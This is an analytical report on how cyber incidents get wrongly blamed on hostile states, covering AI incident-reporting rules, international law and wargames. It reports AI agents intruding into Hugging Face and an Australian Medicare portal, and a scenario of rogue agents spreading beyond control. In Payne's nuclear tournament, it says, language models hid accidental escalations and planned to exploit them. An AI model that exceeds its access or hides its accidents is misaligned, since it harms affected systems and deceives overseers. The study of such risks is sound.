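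It is unclear whether Bray believed what he said. The inquiry shifted to whether false statements had been made to Congress, and the inspector general referred it to federal prosecutors, who declined to bring a case. Bray may have believed his explanation, since he had given a similar one for a crash after an earlier Oliver programme in 2014. Ajit Pai, the agency's chairman, blamed Bray and said that some of Bray's staff had disagreed but felt unable to tell Pai's office. In any case, the explanation was convenient for the agency, because an attack by hackers was less embarrassing than a website that could not handle a surge of angry citizens. The agency never accused a foreign government.

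| Case | Why it looked hostile | First public doubt | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2011 | A login from Russia | About a week after the state's note | About three weeks |
| Burlington Electric, 2016 | A match with a list of addresses linked to Russian hackers | The same evening | Three days, in outline |
| Iberia, 2025 | A huge loss of power within seconds | The next day | Almost eleven months |
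| FCC, 2017 | A sudden flood of traffic | Within days | Fifteen months |

### Yahoo and the "state-sponsored" attacker

In September 2016 Yahoo announced that a "state-sponsored actor" had stolen data from at least 500 million accounts two years earlier. Many companies use this phrase after a breach. It suggests that the attacker had a government's resources and that ordinary precautions would have been useless. InfoArmor, a security company, soon disputed Yahoo's account and attributed the theft to professional criminals.

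Both turned out to be partly right. In March 2017 the US Justice Department charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and two criminal hackers it said had worked with them. According to the indictment, one of the hackers also used his access to Yahoo to make money for himself. Blaming a state was therefore justified, but it left out the criminals.

It also did not excuse Yahoo's silence. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, found in 2018 that Yahoo's security team had learned of the theft by Russian hackers within days, in December 2014, but the company did not tell investors for almost two years. Yahoo's successor paid a $35 million penalty. A company can be right about who attacked it and still be at fault for weak defences or for keeping the breach secret.

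### Who gains from a foreign culprit

Managers who face lawsuits from customers probably gain most from blaming foreign hackers, because negligence is harder to prove against the victim of a foreign intelligence service. Public officials can escape questions about old equipment and ignored advice, and security agencies may gain funding and authority. Cybersecurity companies profit from frightening stories, but they also need a reputation for accuracy. Two of the sharpest critics of the list behind the Burlington alarm were executives of such companies, Robert Lee of Dragos and Dmitri Alperovitch of CrowdStrike. Alperovitch was not generally reluctant to accuse Russia, which he had already blamed for hacking the Democratic Party.

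A false accusation most obviously harms the accused country, but customers may also lose a claim for compensation. Everyone who depends on the faulty system is harmed too if its owner improves the firewall without fixing the fault. In Spain, a mistaken finding of sabotage could have delayed the changes to voltage control that the European panel recommends.

A simple calculation shows when a false claim would pay. Let *S* be what a company saves if people believe that a state attacked it, *e* the chance that somebody exposes the claim, and *F* the extra cost in fines and lost trust if that happens. The claim pays on average if

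(1 − *e*)*S* > *eF*.

With invented values of $60 million for *S*, $100 million for *F* and 30% for *e*, the expected saving is $42 million and the expected cost is $30 million, so lying saves money on average. If giving outside investigators access to the logs raises *e* to 50%, the expected saving falls to $30 million and the expected cost rises to $50 million, so lying loses money on average. Few companies would calculate this so coldly. A manager with an ambiguous log is more likely to accept the convenient explanation and stop investigating.

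### When insurance makes a state culprit expensive

Insurance, however, can discourage a company from blaming a foreign state. Many property policies exclude damage from war or from "hostile or warlike" acts by a government, so the accusation may give the insurer a reason not to pay.

Two disputes over NotPetya showed this risk. NotPetya was destructive malware that spread in June 2017 from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The American and British governments attributed it to the Russian military in February 2018. The drug company Merck claimed losses of about $1.4 billion, and its insurers invoked the war exclusion. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in 2021. An appeals court agreed in 2023, reasoning that the exclusion applied only if military action was involved and did not cover a cyberattack on a non-military company. Merck and the remaining insurers settled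 in January 2024. Mondelez, a food company, sued Zurich American over losses of more than $100 million and settled in 2022, before any court decided the case. The New Jersey judgment does not bind courts elsewhere.

Insurers have since rewritten their policies. In 2022 Lloyd's of London told its members to exclude the most damaging state-backed cyberattacks from specialised cyber policies issued or renewed from the end of March 2023. Those policies also had to set out how the parties would decide whether a state was responsible. Under some model clauses for the London market, that decision depends first on whether the government of the country where the damaged computers are located blames another state. If a minister blames a foreign state in a speech, companies in the minister's country could therefore lose their insurance payouts.

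In the calculation above, a lost insurance payment *I* reduces the gain from successfully blaming a state from *S* to *S* − *I*. If *I* is $50 million, the company stands to gain only $10 million by blaming a state and would do better to tell the truth. But the exclusion can also discourage accuracy, because it gives the insured company a reason to call a real state attack a crime or an accident, and the insurer a reason to blame a state for an accident.

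### What AI developers must report

An AI developer whose agent has damaged somebody else's systems could also blame a hacker, claiming that an outsider stole an account or planted an instruction for the agent to read. Such attacks do happen, and the developer holds most of the evidence. OpenAI admitted responsibility a day after linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, but another company might keep quiet or choose the explanation that suits it. A legal duty to report would make that harder, since a false statement to a regulator carries its own penalties.

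The policy researchers Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. General rules still apply, but many make the victim responsible for reporting. For example, a company listed on an American stock exchange must disclose a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

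California and New York have gone further. California's Senate Bill 53 has applied to developers of the most advanced models since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds precise deadlines. The AI Act also has separate reporting rules for AI systems in high-risk uses, which are not yet fully in force.

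| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Nobody, for AI incidents as such | None |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The state government | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
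| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to 15 for other harm |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No regulator | None |

These duties might not cover the kind of accident that a government could mistake for an attack. California's definition includes loss of control over a model, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify, but the low-impact intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal almost certainly would not. The European definition also depends largely on serious harm. Yet an intruder that copied files from a defence ministry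 could cause a diplomatic crisis without damaging anything.

The deadlines also start too late to help much, because they run from when the developer discovers or establishes the incident. If a 72-hour rule had covered the Medicare intrusion, it would have removed most of the four weeks that OpenAI waited before telling anyone in Australia, but none of the eight weeks before that. The report would also have gone to a regulator, and none of the AI rules in the table gives the victim, who decides whom to blame, a general right to hear from the developer directly.

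Lee and Hedlin mainly complain that governments cannot share information that companies have not given them. Two federal bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The White House accord commits companies to finding and correcting safety problems but does not require them to notify a regulator. The administration's "Super Intelligence Force" is working on ways to report breaches and other AI incidents, but it has no regulatory powers, so its recommendations would need enforceable rules to back them.

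The US government also has little capacity to check what it hears. According to Lee and Hedlin, the main federal body for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, although American companies released 59 notable models in 2025 and British companies released one. They want binding tests and outside auditors chosen and paid by an industry body or a government agency. They say the Chinese state has wide authority over technology companies, but many of the country's best technical experts work at research institutes that cannot demand to see a company's internal logs.

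Faster reporting would bring its own risk. The water district in Illinois and the utility in Vermont both reported what they had seen, and officials' handling of those reports led to the false stories. If a developer sends a regulator an early, half-understood account of an AI agent inside a foreign network, a leak could start the accusation that the report was meant to prevent. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, which should help but will not stop every leak. Officials could also call the person whose name is in the log before they circulate a theory, which nobody did in Illinois. Lunderville said that Burlington Electric would keep reporting to federal authorities despite the leak, but an AI company that feared lawsuits might wait to report until it was certain.

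## RAND's simulated crisis with an unattributed AI attack

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a simulation four times over two months beginning in spring 2025 in which players had to respond to a deadly failure of AI agents before knowing what caused it. No government has yet faced this situation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports that the players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected. If the culprit was an AI system nobody controlled, they wanted China's help, and acting against China would have made that help very hard to get.

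### Four rehearsals of the same crisis

The exercise, called Robot Insurgency, took two hours and required no preparation. The players formed a mock Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group within the National Security Council that advises the American president. A facilitator played the national security adviser. The exercise is part of a series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people at every intellectual task. RAND set the crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and told players to assume that politics and technology had otherwise changed little.

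In the first half, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a fictional intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss possible culprits, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

The second half of the game is set a week later. Officials have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody controls them or knows their goals. The players review their earlier advice and decide what to recommend now.

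RAND's table of participants adds up to 50 players, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of whom had held senior decision-making posts, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The last group consisted entirely of current or former officials, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts. Despite these differences, every group spent time considering who was responsible.

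### Three suspects, two policies

| Suspect | Response the players associated with it | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly and stop the agent from spreading | Close partner |

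The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking Beijing to help search the world's networks for a runaway program, but the second and third responses are compatible because both include China. The most urgent question was therefore whether China was responsible, and officials might be able to answer that before they knew who was. Evidence that Chinese networks were suffering the same attack would help, but it would not prove China's innocence, because malware can escape and harm the country that made it.

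Either mistake would be serious. If China was guilty and Washington asked for its help, American officials might reveal weaknesses to the attacker and give it more time. If an AI agent was responsible and Washington mobilised against China, the agent would keep spreading while the two countries best able to stop it confronted each other. The second mistake also seems harder to undo, because Washington could quickly stop sharing information but could not easily persuade China that a mobilisation near Taiwan had been a misunderstanding.

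Knowing that AI agents had carried out the attack would not have shown who was to blame. The players also wanted reliable ways to find an agent's owner or origin, and to tell an accident from an intentional attack. They doubted that the government could do this alone, because most AI specialists work for private companies and the owners of the affected networks would hold much of the evidence.

Smith and colleagues report which response players linked to each suspect, but not how many players would have recommended that the president act against China during the first week. The exercise therefore gives no estimate of how often officials would blame the wrong culprit. Players also learned the culprit's identity after a week, whereas OpenAI took about eight weeks to find its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal.

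### Fear of the next attack

All four groups worried that more attacks were coming. Players said that uncertainty about this would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures, even disruptive ones. Waiting for an investigation would be uncomfortable. If officials believed, to use an invented figure, that there was a 10% chance of another attack each day, they would put the chance of at least one during a week's investigation at about 52% (1 − 0.9⁷).

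That fear is a good reason to strengthen defences but a much weaker reason to retaliate. Threatening China could deter further attacks only if China had ordered the first one. An agent that nobody controls would keep attacking, and the threat would waste time and goodwill.

Players also asked for ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis. This makes sense whoever attacked, but forces sent to deter can look as if they are preparing to strike. Chinese leaders would see them arrive while their own systems were failing, and might suspect that the United States had caused the failures. Nobody in the exercise played China, so RAND could not observe how that suspicion might develop.

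### Measures that make sense whoever did it

The players looked for steps that would be worth taking regardless of the attack's origin, which Smith and colleagues call attribution-agnostic or "no-regret" responses. They identified three:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military assets, including command and communication systems;
- isolating data centres that might be compromised;
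- preparing plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

If a measure would do more good than harm under every possible explanation, its expected benefit is positive however likely each explanation is. Officials who disagree about the culprit can therefore still agree to act. Mobilising against China has a net benefit only if China is guilty, so the case for it depends on the probabilities that officials know least about.

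Few "no-regret" measures pass this test as easily as their name suggests. Shutting down a data centre that hosts an intruder may also cut off a hospital's records. The players did not know which systems were most vulnerable, doubted that the government could organise a large shutdown, and asked for estimates of the economic damage it would do. Switching machines off can also erase evidence from their memory. Investigators would need to copy it first, since it might be the best proof of whose agent the intruder was.

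A rival might also misread a defensive step. If the United States suddenly hardened its military command networks and moved officials to backup communications, China might conclude that it was preparing to fight. Explaining the measures to Beijing would reduce that risk, if there were a trusted way to do so. Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI, set up before any crisis. The US–China AI incident channel announced in September 2026 may partly meet that need.

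### How much weight the exercise can bear

The strongest reason for caution is that RAND had no comparison group of players who faced the same crisis but knew the culprit from the start, so it could not measure the effect of not knowing. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the proposed courses of action between the four runs, so they are not exact repetitions. It says that future players may have access to rapid attribution, which would come closer to providing that comparison.

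The findings rest on notes rather than recorded choices. Note-takers wrote down what players said they needed and what the discussion implied they needed. RAND analysts who had watched then decided which judgements had mattered most. Another team might have interpreted the same conversations differently, particularly where players disagreed.

The exercise's design may have made some answers more likely. Players discussed courses of action that their fictional staffs had prepared, and the first half of the scenario had already raised both military options against suspected states and shutdowns to contain AI agents. The sharp choice between confronting China and cooperating with it could partly reflect those options. Because the exercise was about AGI, players also had an obvious reason to suspect an AI agent, which officials facing a real power failure would not have.

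All the roles were American too. A French or Indian committee might have suspected somebody else, perhaps even the United States. These limits are ordinary for a tabletop exercise, and RAND designed this one to find out what officials would want to know, not to predict what they would do. The exercise is fairly convincing evidence that the choice between suspects matters, because it is easy to see, even without players, that the responses to different suspects conflict.

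### Wargames in which a state was guilty

Three American wargames offer partial evidence of how people behave when attribution is uncertain, though none involved an AI accident. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, 2025) describes how the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave senior experts the roles of cabinet members after a deadly cyberattack. Each game combined an attack on the United States with a foreign crisis.

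| Suspect | Attack | Confidence in the attribution | Main reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Blackout in winter, with a few indirect deaths | Very low | Players split between accusing Russia and waiting |
| China | Poisoned water in Chicago, with thousands ill and some deaths | Low | Players concentrated on Taiwan |
| Iran | Breach of the Hoover Dam, with thousands of deaths | High | Players called for immediate military strikes |

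Players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure who had attacked. In the Russian game, one security company was confident that Moscow was responsible, another blamed activist hackers, and the National Security Agency had not decided. Some players wanted to accuse Russia anyway, and one said, "We should be willing to jump the gun." Others thought allies would not support the use of force on such evidence. The games also differed in the number of deaths and the strength of the adversary, and Harding acknowledges that more games would be needed to separate these effects.

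The Chinese game may have the most worrying implications for an AI accident. China had begun a quarantine of Taiwan, which seemed to make the players less inclined to question who had poisoned the water. They mentioned Taiwan 50 times and Chicago 11 times. They were already planning how to oppose China, and the attack gave them one more reason to do so. If a stray AI agent had caused the water plant to fail, they might have treated the accident the same way, without examining it closely.

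Harding also found that players did not ask what the attacker had intended. When the organisers raised the subject, most players in all three games said it did not matter. RAND's players, by contrast, wanted to know whether an AI agent's attack was accidental. The difference may arise because a state was the attacker in Harding's games, and the doubt was over how much harm it had meant to do. With an AI accident, there is a more basic doubt about whether any government acted at all.

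Still, one exchange suggests how a government could hold a rival responsible for an accident. A player argued that anyone who puts lye into drinking water knows people will die, so the attacker must have accepted the deaths. A country harmed by an American AI agent could similarly argue that the US government knew such agents were breaking out of tests and let companies keep running them. That accusation of recklessness would be easier to support than one of deliberate attack, but it might lead to the same demand for punishment.

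Practical obstacles slowed retaliation in the Russian game. A player with cyber expertise warned that a cyberattack on Russian infrastructure would probably take weeks to prepare, because the tools are rarely ready for use. Investigators could use those weeks to find the real culprit. But the delay could also make things worse if impatient leaders turned to missiles or aircraft, which are ready sooner and visible to the public.

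### Other exercises with AI

Robot Insurgency seems to be the only published exercise of 2025–26 in which officials had to respond to an AI incident before they knew that AI agents were behind it. RAND has run other exercises on related problems. In ten from the same series, *Infinite Potential*, involving 119 people, an AI-generated virus was accidentally released and caused a pandemic while several states and other groups raced to obtain similar weapons (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

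Those players debated issues including the thresholds for escalation and deterrence, and they gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. A virus would be even harder to handle than a cyberattack in one respect, because a government can isolate a data centre within hours, but an epidemic would continue while officials argued over whether its release was deliberate. Early warning is useful even when the source is unknown, since doctors need to find the infection whether it came from an accident or an enemy.

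*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 players acted as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the state had backed the company that made it.

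These players knew who the attackers were, but they still spent time debating what they were facing because they had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis. They also could not independently assess the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. A government that cannot check its own developer's account would struggle to persuade a rival to accept it. A state that had funded the developer would have another problem, because its denial would protect its investment.

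### Accidents in Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and then chose an action that could differ from it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

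Payne's program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, to represent a technical failure, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised act. This could happen whenever a model chose to announce that it was considering nuclear weapons, or chose anything more extreme. The chance was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation, and the replacement was one to three steps more extreme. The program told the affected model that the escalation was accidental, but the opponent saw only the resulting action.

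At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games (86%). That figure mainly reflects the game's rules and does not measure how often real forces have accidents. Payne counts 268 nuclear-level actions that had a following turn, about 13 per game. If each had a 10% risk of causing an accident, 13 actions would produce at least one accident in about 75% of games. With a 15% risk, the share would be about 88%.

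The models' behavior afterwards is more informative. They could have admitted an accident in their public statements, but in several examples Payne quotes, a model apparently did not disclose it and planned to benefit from the misunderstanding. Claude reasoned that its accident might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move. GPT-5.2 saw an opportunity in seeming unpredictable. Gemini expected its rival to think it more reckless than it was, and intended to use that reputation to secure territory. All three expected the rival to take the accident as evidence of their character.

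The information given to the opponent also encouraged that reading. Each model received a record of the other side's promises and actions, along with a longer-lasting list of "significant past deceptions" that included large nuclear escalations beyond a stated intention. A large enough accident would apparently have appeared on that list too, so the program would have presented it to the victim as a deception. An intelligence file might mislead its readers in the same way if analysts had already classified a failure as an attack.

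Accidents also contributed to the worst outcomes. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it, in one game. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and a campaign of tactical strikes, respectively, and the program raised both to the maximum. GPT-5.2 had described the tactical strikes as limited to military targets, so an opponent who then saw its cities destroyed would have had good reason to think GPT-5.2 had lied.

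### From model players to officials and their advisers

The tournament is poor evidence of how officials would respond to an AI accident. The simulated leaders in Payne's tournament had no allies to consult, could not call each other and gained territory only at the other's expense, which rewarded concealment. Real leaders have a stronger interest in avoiding a war that would harm both countries. Payne also cites an earlier comparison in which language models were considerably more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

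His accidents also differ from an AI agent's accident in that the side responsible always knew what had happened and had to decide whether to admit it, whereas OpenAI at first did not know it had anything to admit. The tournament is therefore evidence about whether a leader would disclose an accident, but hardly any evidence about whether anyone would discover one.

The results are more relevant to an AI system that advises officials, though still only as a warning. No model ever chose one of the eight options that involved a concession. An adviser with the same tendency would be little use to a government whose company had caused the damage, since an apology or an offer of compensation might be the best way to prevent a reprisal. GPT-5.2 also became much more aggressive in games with a deadline, where its average action rose from 78 to 200 on Payne's scale. A government that tested an adviser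 under calm conditions could therefore misjudge what it would recommend in a crisis.

But Payne told the models to act as rival leaders, and an AI adviser would have different instructions. He tested only three models, and newer versions have since replaced them. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. He also didn't ask any model to work out who had caused an unexplained incident. Officials could test that by giving an AI adviser invented records of an AI accident during a dispute with a rival, once with a deadline and once without, and checking whether it considers an accident before it recommends a response.

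## Albania 2022 and when collective defence applies to a digital attack

In 2022 Albania blamed Iran for a cyberattack that disabled its public services. Its prime minister, Edi Rama, considered asking NATO for collective defence but broke off diplomatic relations with Iran instead. Albania probably accused the right state, but a NATO member that mistook an AI accident for an attack would face the same choice under the same rules.

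### The attack and the accusation

The intruders had been inside the government's network for about 14 months before the attack. According to CCDCOE's *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)*, they got in through a known flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software and copied email for about a year. On 15 July 2022 they released ransomware, which locks files, and then a wiper, which deletes them. Albania provided 95% of its government services online and had to shut many of them down.

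Four days later, when reporters in Brussels asked Rama whether Russia was behind the attack, he replied that he could not say, according to Global Voices. Russia was an obvious suspect, five months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but investigators traced the attack to Iran. In the ransom note, the attackers asked why Albanians' taxes should benefit "DURRES terrorists". Albania had given refuge to about 3,000 members of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an Iranian opposition group with a compound near the port of Durrës, and a conference linked to the group was due to start there on 23 July. The security company Mandiant found malware associated with Iran, and Microsoft connected the intruders to Iran's intelligence ministry.

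A forger could have written the ransom note, but a year of quiet email theft would have been much harder to fake. Albania also let the FBI and Microsoft help investigate.

Rama accused Iran on 7 September, 54 days after the attack. In the statement reproduced in USIP's *Albania Cuts Ties with Iran Over Cyberattack*, he called it "State-sponsored aggression" and gave Iran's embassy staff 24 hours to leave. He also said that the attackers had done minimal damage compared with their goals and had not irreversibly wiped any data, and that every system was working again. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on Iran's Cyberattack Against Albania* (2022), issued the same day, described an attack that "destroyed government data". Both accounts could be true if Albania had backups. Iran's mission to the UN rejected the accusation in its *Letter dated 10 September 2022 to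 the UN SG*.

CCDCOE, citing Politico, reports that Albania considered invoking Article 5, NATO's collective defence clause, but decided against it. The CyberWire's *Iran and Albania* quotes Prime Minister Edi Rama telling the Washington Post that the attackers had meant to send Albania "back to the full paper age". *Iran's Cyber Attack On Albania Warrants Increased NATO Involvement*, an opinion article in International Business Times, argued that the operations were armed attacks. *Iran Seriously Misjudged Things when it Attacked Albania*, an opinion article in International Policy Digest, praised Rama for not turning the dispute into a coalition fight. An appeal to Article 5 might well have failed anyway, because nobody had died and the services were back.

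Despite his restraint, hackers attacked again on 9 September, hitting the police system that records who enters and leaves Albania and causing queues at the border. CCDCOE describes this second attack as apparent retaliation for the break in relations.

### What the allies were willing to say

The United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry and its minister, and USCYBERCOM's *Committed Partners in Cyberspace* (2023) describes a later American mission to hunt for intruders in Albanian networks. The NATO allies were more careful about blaming Iran. In a joint statement reproduced by NATO, they condemned the attack and mentioned "possible collective responses". They said they "acknowledge" that Albania and others had blamed Iran, but made no finding of their own. The European Union's foreign policy chief expressed full solidarity with Albania without naming Iran.

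NATO's response was vague, as Codreanu says, but the alliance would have had no finding to withdraw if the evidence against Iran had later proved unreliable.

Montenegro, a neighbouring NATO member, suffered a ransomware attack the same summer (NPR Illinois, 2022). Its security agency quickly blamed Russia. A criminal gang then claimed the attack, and a government minister named the gang as the culprit. If Montenegro had appealed to NATO in the first few days, it would have relied on an accusation that its government's later account undercut.

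### What NATO has promised

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, the allies treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each must then help by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which need not include force. At their summit in Wales in September 2014, allied leaders agreed that they could invoke Article 5 over a cyberattack and would decide case by case. In June 2021 they added that the combined impact of several significant cyber operations might, in certain circumstances, amount to an armed attack. The Christian Science Monitor's *With Russian hackers in mind, NATO takes hard look at cyber strategy* wrongly dates the 2014 decision to 2019.

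NATO deliberately publishes no precise threshold for when a digital attack triggers collective defence. George Robertson, NATO's secretary general in 2001, told The Times in September 2026 that he thinks governments will know a sufficiently serious attack when they see one, according to Dnes.bg's *Лорд Робъртсън, ръководил НАТО*. The lack of a published threshold leaves an attacker unsure how much it can get away with, but it also means a frightened government could mistake an accident for an armed attack.

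The 2021 rule creates another problem if hundreds of companies rent the same foreign AI model and their agents cause dozens of small failures in one month. Analysts could easily mistake the failures for a campaign, because agents running on the same model, and perhaps the same servers, would leave similar technical traces. The Tallinn Manual would add incidents together only if one party, or several acting in concert, had caused them, so officials would have to establish this before combining the failures.

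The North Atlantic Council, where every member has a seat, decides by consensus, so one member's firm objection can block a decision. Article 4 is much easier to use, because any member can ask for consultations if it thinks its security is threatened. Poland did so in September 2025 after Russian drones entered its airspace, and Estonia did the same that month after Russian fighter jets entered its own. A country whose hospitals had gone offline for unknown reasons could use Article 4 without accusing anyone.

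Allied leaders reaffirmed Article 5 at their Ankara summit in July 2026, according to NATO (2026), and five days later NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026) called Russia's cyber activities a threat to allied security. In December a senior NATO official repeated that a large-scale cyberattack could justify invoking Article 5, according to UNN's *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China* (2026). None of these statements changed the threshold for invoking Article 5. The practical changes concern defence. The allies' updated cyber pledge now requires them to assess how mature their cybersecurity is, according to Atlantic Council's *How NATO is facing mounting cybersecurity challenges*.

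### The EU, Japan and Australia

Other alliances have made similar promises, but with fewer governments in a position to object.

| Commitment | Trigger | Position on cyberattacks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, Article 5 | Armed attack in Europe or North America | Could qualify (2014); several together might (2021) | All members by consensus; each chooses its own contribution |
| EU treaty, Article 42(7) | Armed aggression on a member's territory | EU institutions accept that a very serious one could qualify | The victim invokes it and arranges help with each of the others |
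| US–Japan security treaty | Armed attack in territory that Japan administers | Could qualify in certain circumstances (2019) | The two governments, case by case |
| ANZUS treaty (US and Australia) | Armed attack in the Pacific area | Both agreed in 2011 to consult over a serious one | Each government, under its own constitution |

The EU clause is worded more strongly than NATO's, since members owe the victim aid "by all the means in their power". It also requires no collective decision at which someone could ask for better evidence. Only France has invoked it, after the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015, and it then negotiated help from its partners one by one. Albania could not have invoked the clause because it was only a candidate for EU membership.

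Japan and Australia would mainly have to persuade the US government. That could be awkward after an AI accident, because the company responsible might well be American, as it was in the Medicare breach.

### Scale and effects

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another, but Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". In a 1986 case brought by Nicaragua against the United States, the International Court of Justice used "scale and effects" to distinguish armed attacks, the gravest uses of force, from lesser ones such as a "mere frontier incident". Sending an armed band across a border can therefore be an armed attack if the same raid by regular troops would have been one, but supplying rebels with weapons is not.

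The Court also held that a state can claim to be defending an ally only if the ally has declared itself under attack and asked for help. NATO could not have used force against Iran on Albania's behalf unless Albania had asked.

The Tallinn Manual applies the same test to cyber operations. Under the manual, an operation that kills people or causes serious physical destruction can be an armed attack, while espionage, data theft and brief interruptions to non-essential services cannot. It records disagreement about whether an operation that causes enormous economic losses but no physical damage could qualify, and about whether Stuxnet did. The United States has a lower threshold than the Court. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, repeated in 2012 the long-standing US view that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence.

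The attack on Albania probably fell short of the Court's test. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were far below the threshold, since the agents copied data and injured nobody. An agent that cut the power to a city in winter, or disabled hospitals for several days, could cause enough deaths and damage to reach it. The dispute would then be about whether harm must be intended to count as an armed attack.

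### Whether an accident can be an armed attack

The Tallinn Manual considers whether a spying operation that unexpectedly wrecks another country's infrastructure is an armed attack. Most of its experts thought that intention was irrelevant and that only the operation's scale and effects mattered. A minority did not consider it an armed attack, but accepted that the victim could act to limit the damage.

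The minority can cite the Court's 2003 judgment on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms. The United States argued that it had acted in self-defence after a missile hit one ship and a mine hit another. The Court asked, among other things, whether Iran had aimed these weapons specifically at the United States, and found no proof that it had. Some lawyers infer that an armed attack requires hostile intent. Others think the passage applies only to the facts of that case, where weapons in a busy war zone might have hit any country's ships.

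The majority's view is easier for a victim to apply, because a government can establish how many people died long before it knows what a foreign developer intended. Even under that view, force in self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate, and the majority accepted that necessity would be a serious obstacle after an unintended attack. If the company has already switched off its agent, the attack is over and a strike would be an unlawful reprisal. If the agent is still running, the company's home government may be able to have it stopped within the hour, so the victim would have to ask that government for help before it could plausibly claim that only force would work.

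The two camps would therefore usually agree about a known accident. Neither view helps much while the victim still thinks the attack was deliberate.

### When a company's agent is its state's act

The UN's International Law Commission set out the main rules on state responsibility in 2001. Under these rules, a state is responsible for what its organs do, even when they exceed their orders. If a military's AI agent went out of control in another country's power grid, the intrusion would therefore be an act of the military's own state. A private company's conduct counts as an act of the state only in limited circumstances, mainly when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

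The International Court of Justice interprets "control" narrowly. In the Nicaragua case it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but was not responsible for their abuses without proof that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. In 1999 a war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test of "overall control", but in 2007 the Court declined to use it to decide whether a state is responsible for a group's actions. Under the Court's test, subsidies, export licences and a board seat for officials would not make the Chinese or American government responsible for an accident at one of its country's AI companies.

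Government contracts make the question harder. UNN reports that OpenAI and NATO announced a partnership in November 2026, under which AI models will look for software vulnerabilities and help to analyse threats. If an agent doing such work for an allied government strayed from that government's network into a Russian one, Moscow could argue that the agent was acting on official instructions. The Commission's commentary suggests asking whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Continuing a search for weaknesses onto a Russian server might count as incidental, and attacking a power station would clearly go beyond the mission, but copying a few passwords during the search would be harder to classify.

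A government can also become responsible for a private act afterwards. Iran did in 1979, when its leaders endorsed and prolonged the militants' occupation of the American embassy in Tehran. Officials would risk the same result if they publicly celebrated a company's accidental intrusion into a rival's network or stopped the company from ending it.

Some governments, including the US government, hold that private groups can commit armed attacks without any state behind them, and that a victim may then use force in another country if that country is unwilling or unable to stop the group. The Court has been sceptical of this argument, which governments developed mainly to deal with terrorists. It would apply poorly to an AI company, since most companies would hurry to shut the agent down once they knew what it was doing.

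### What the company's government must do

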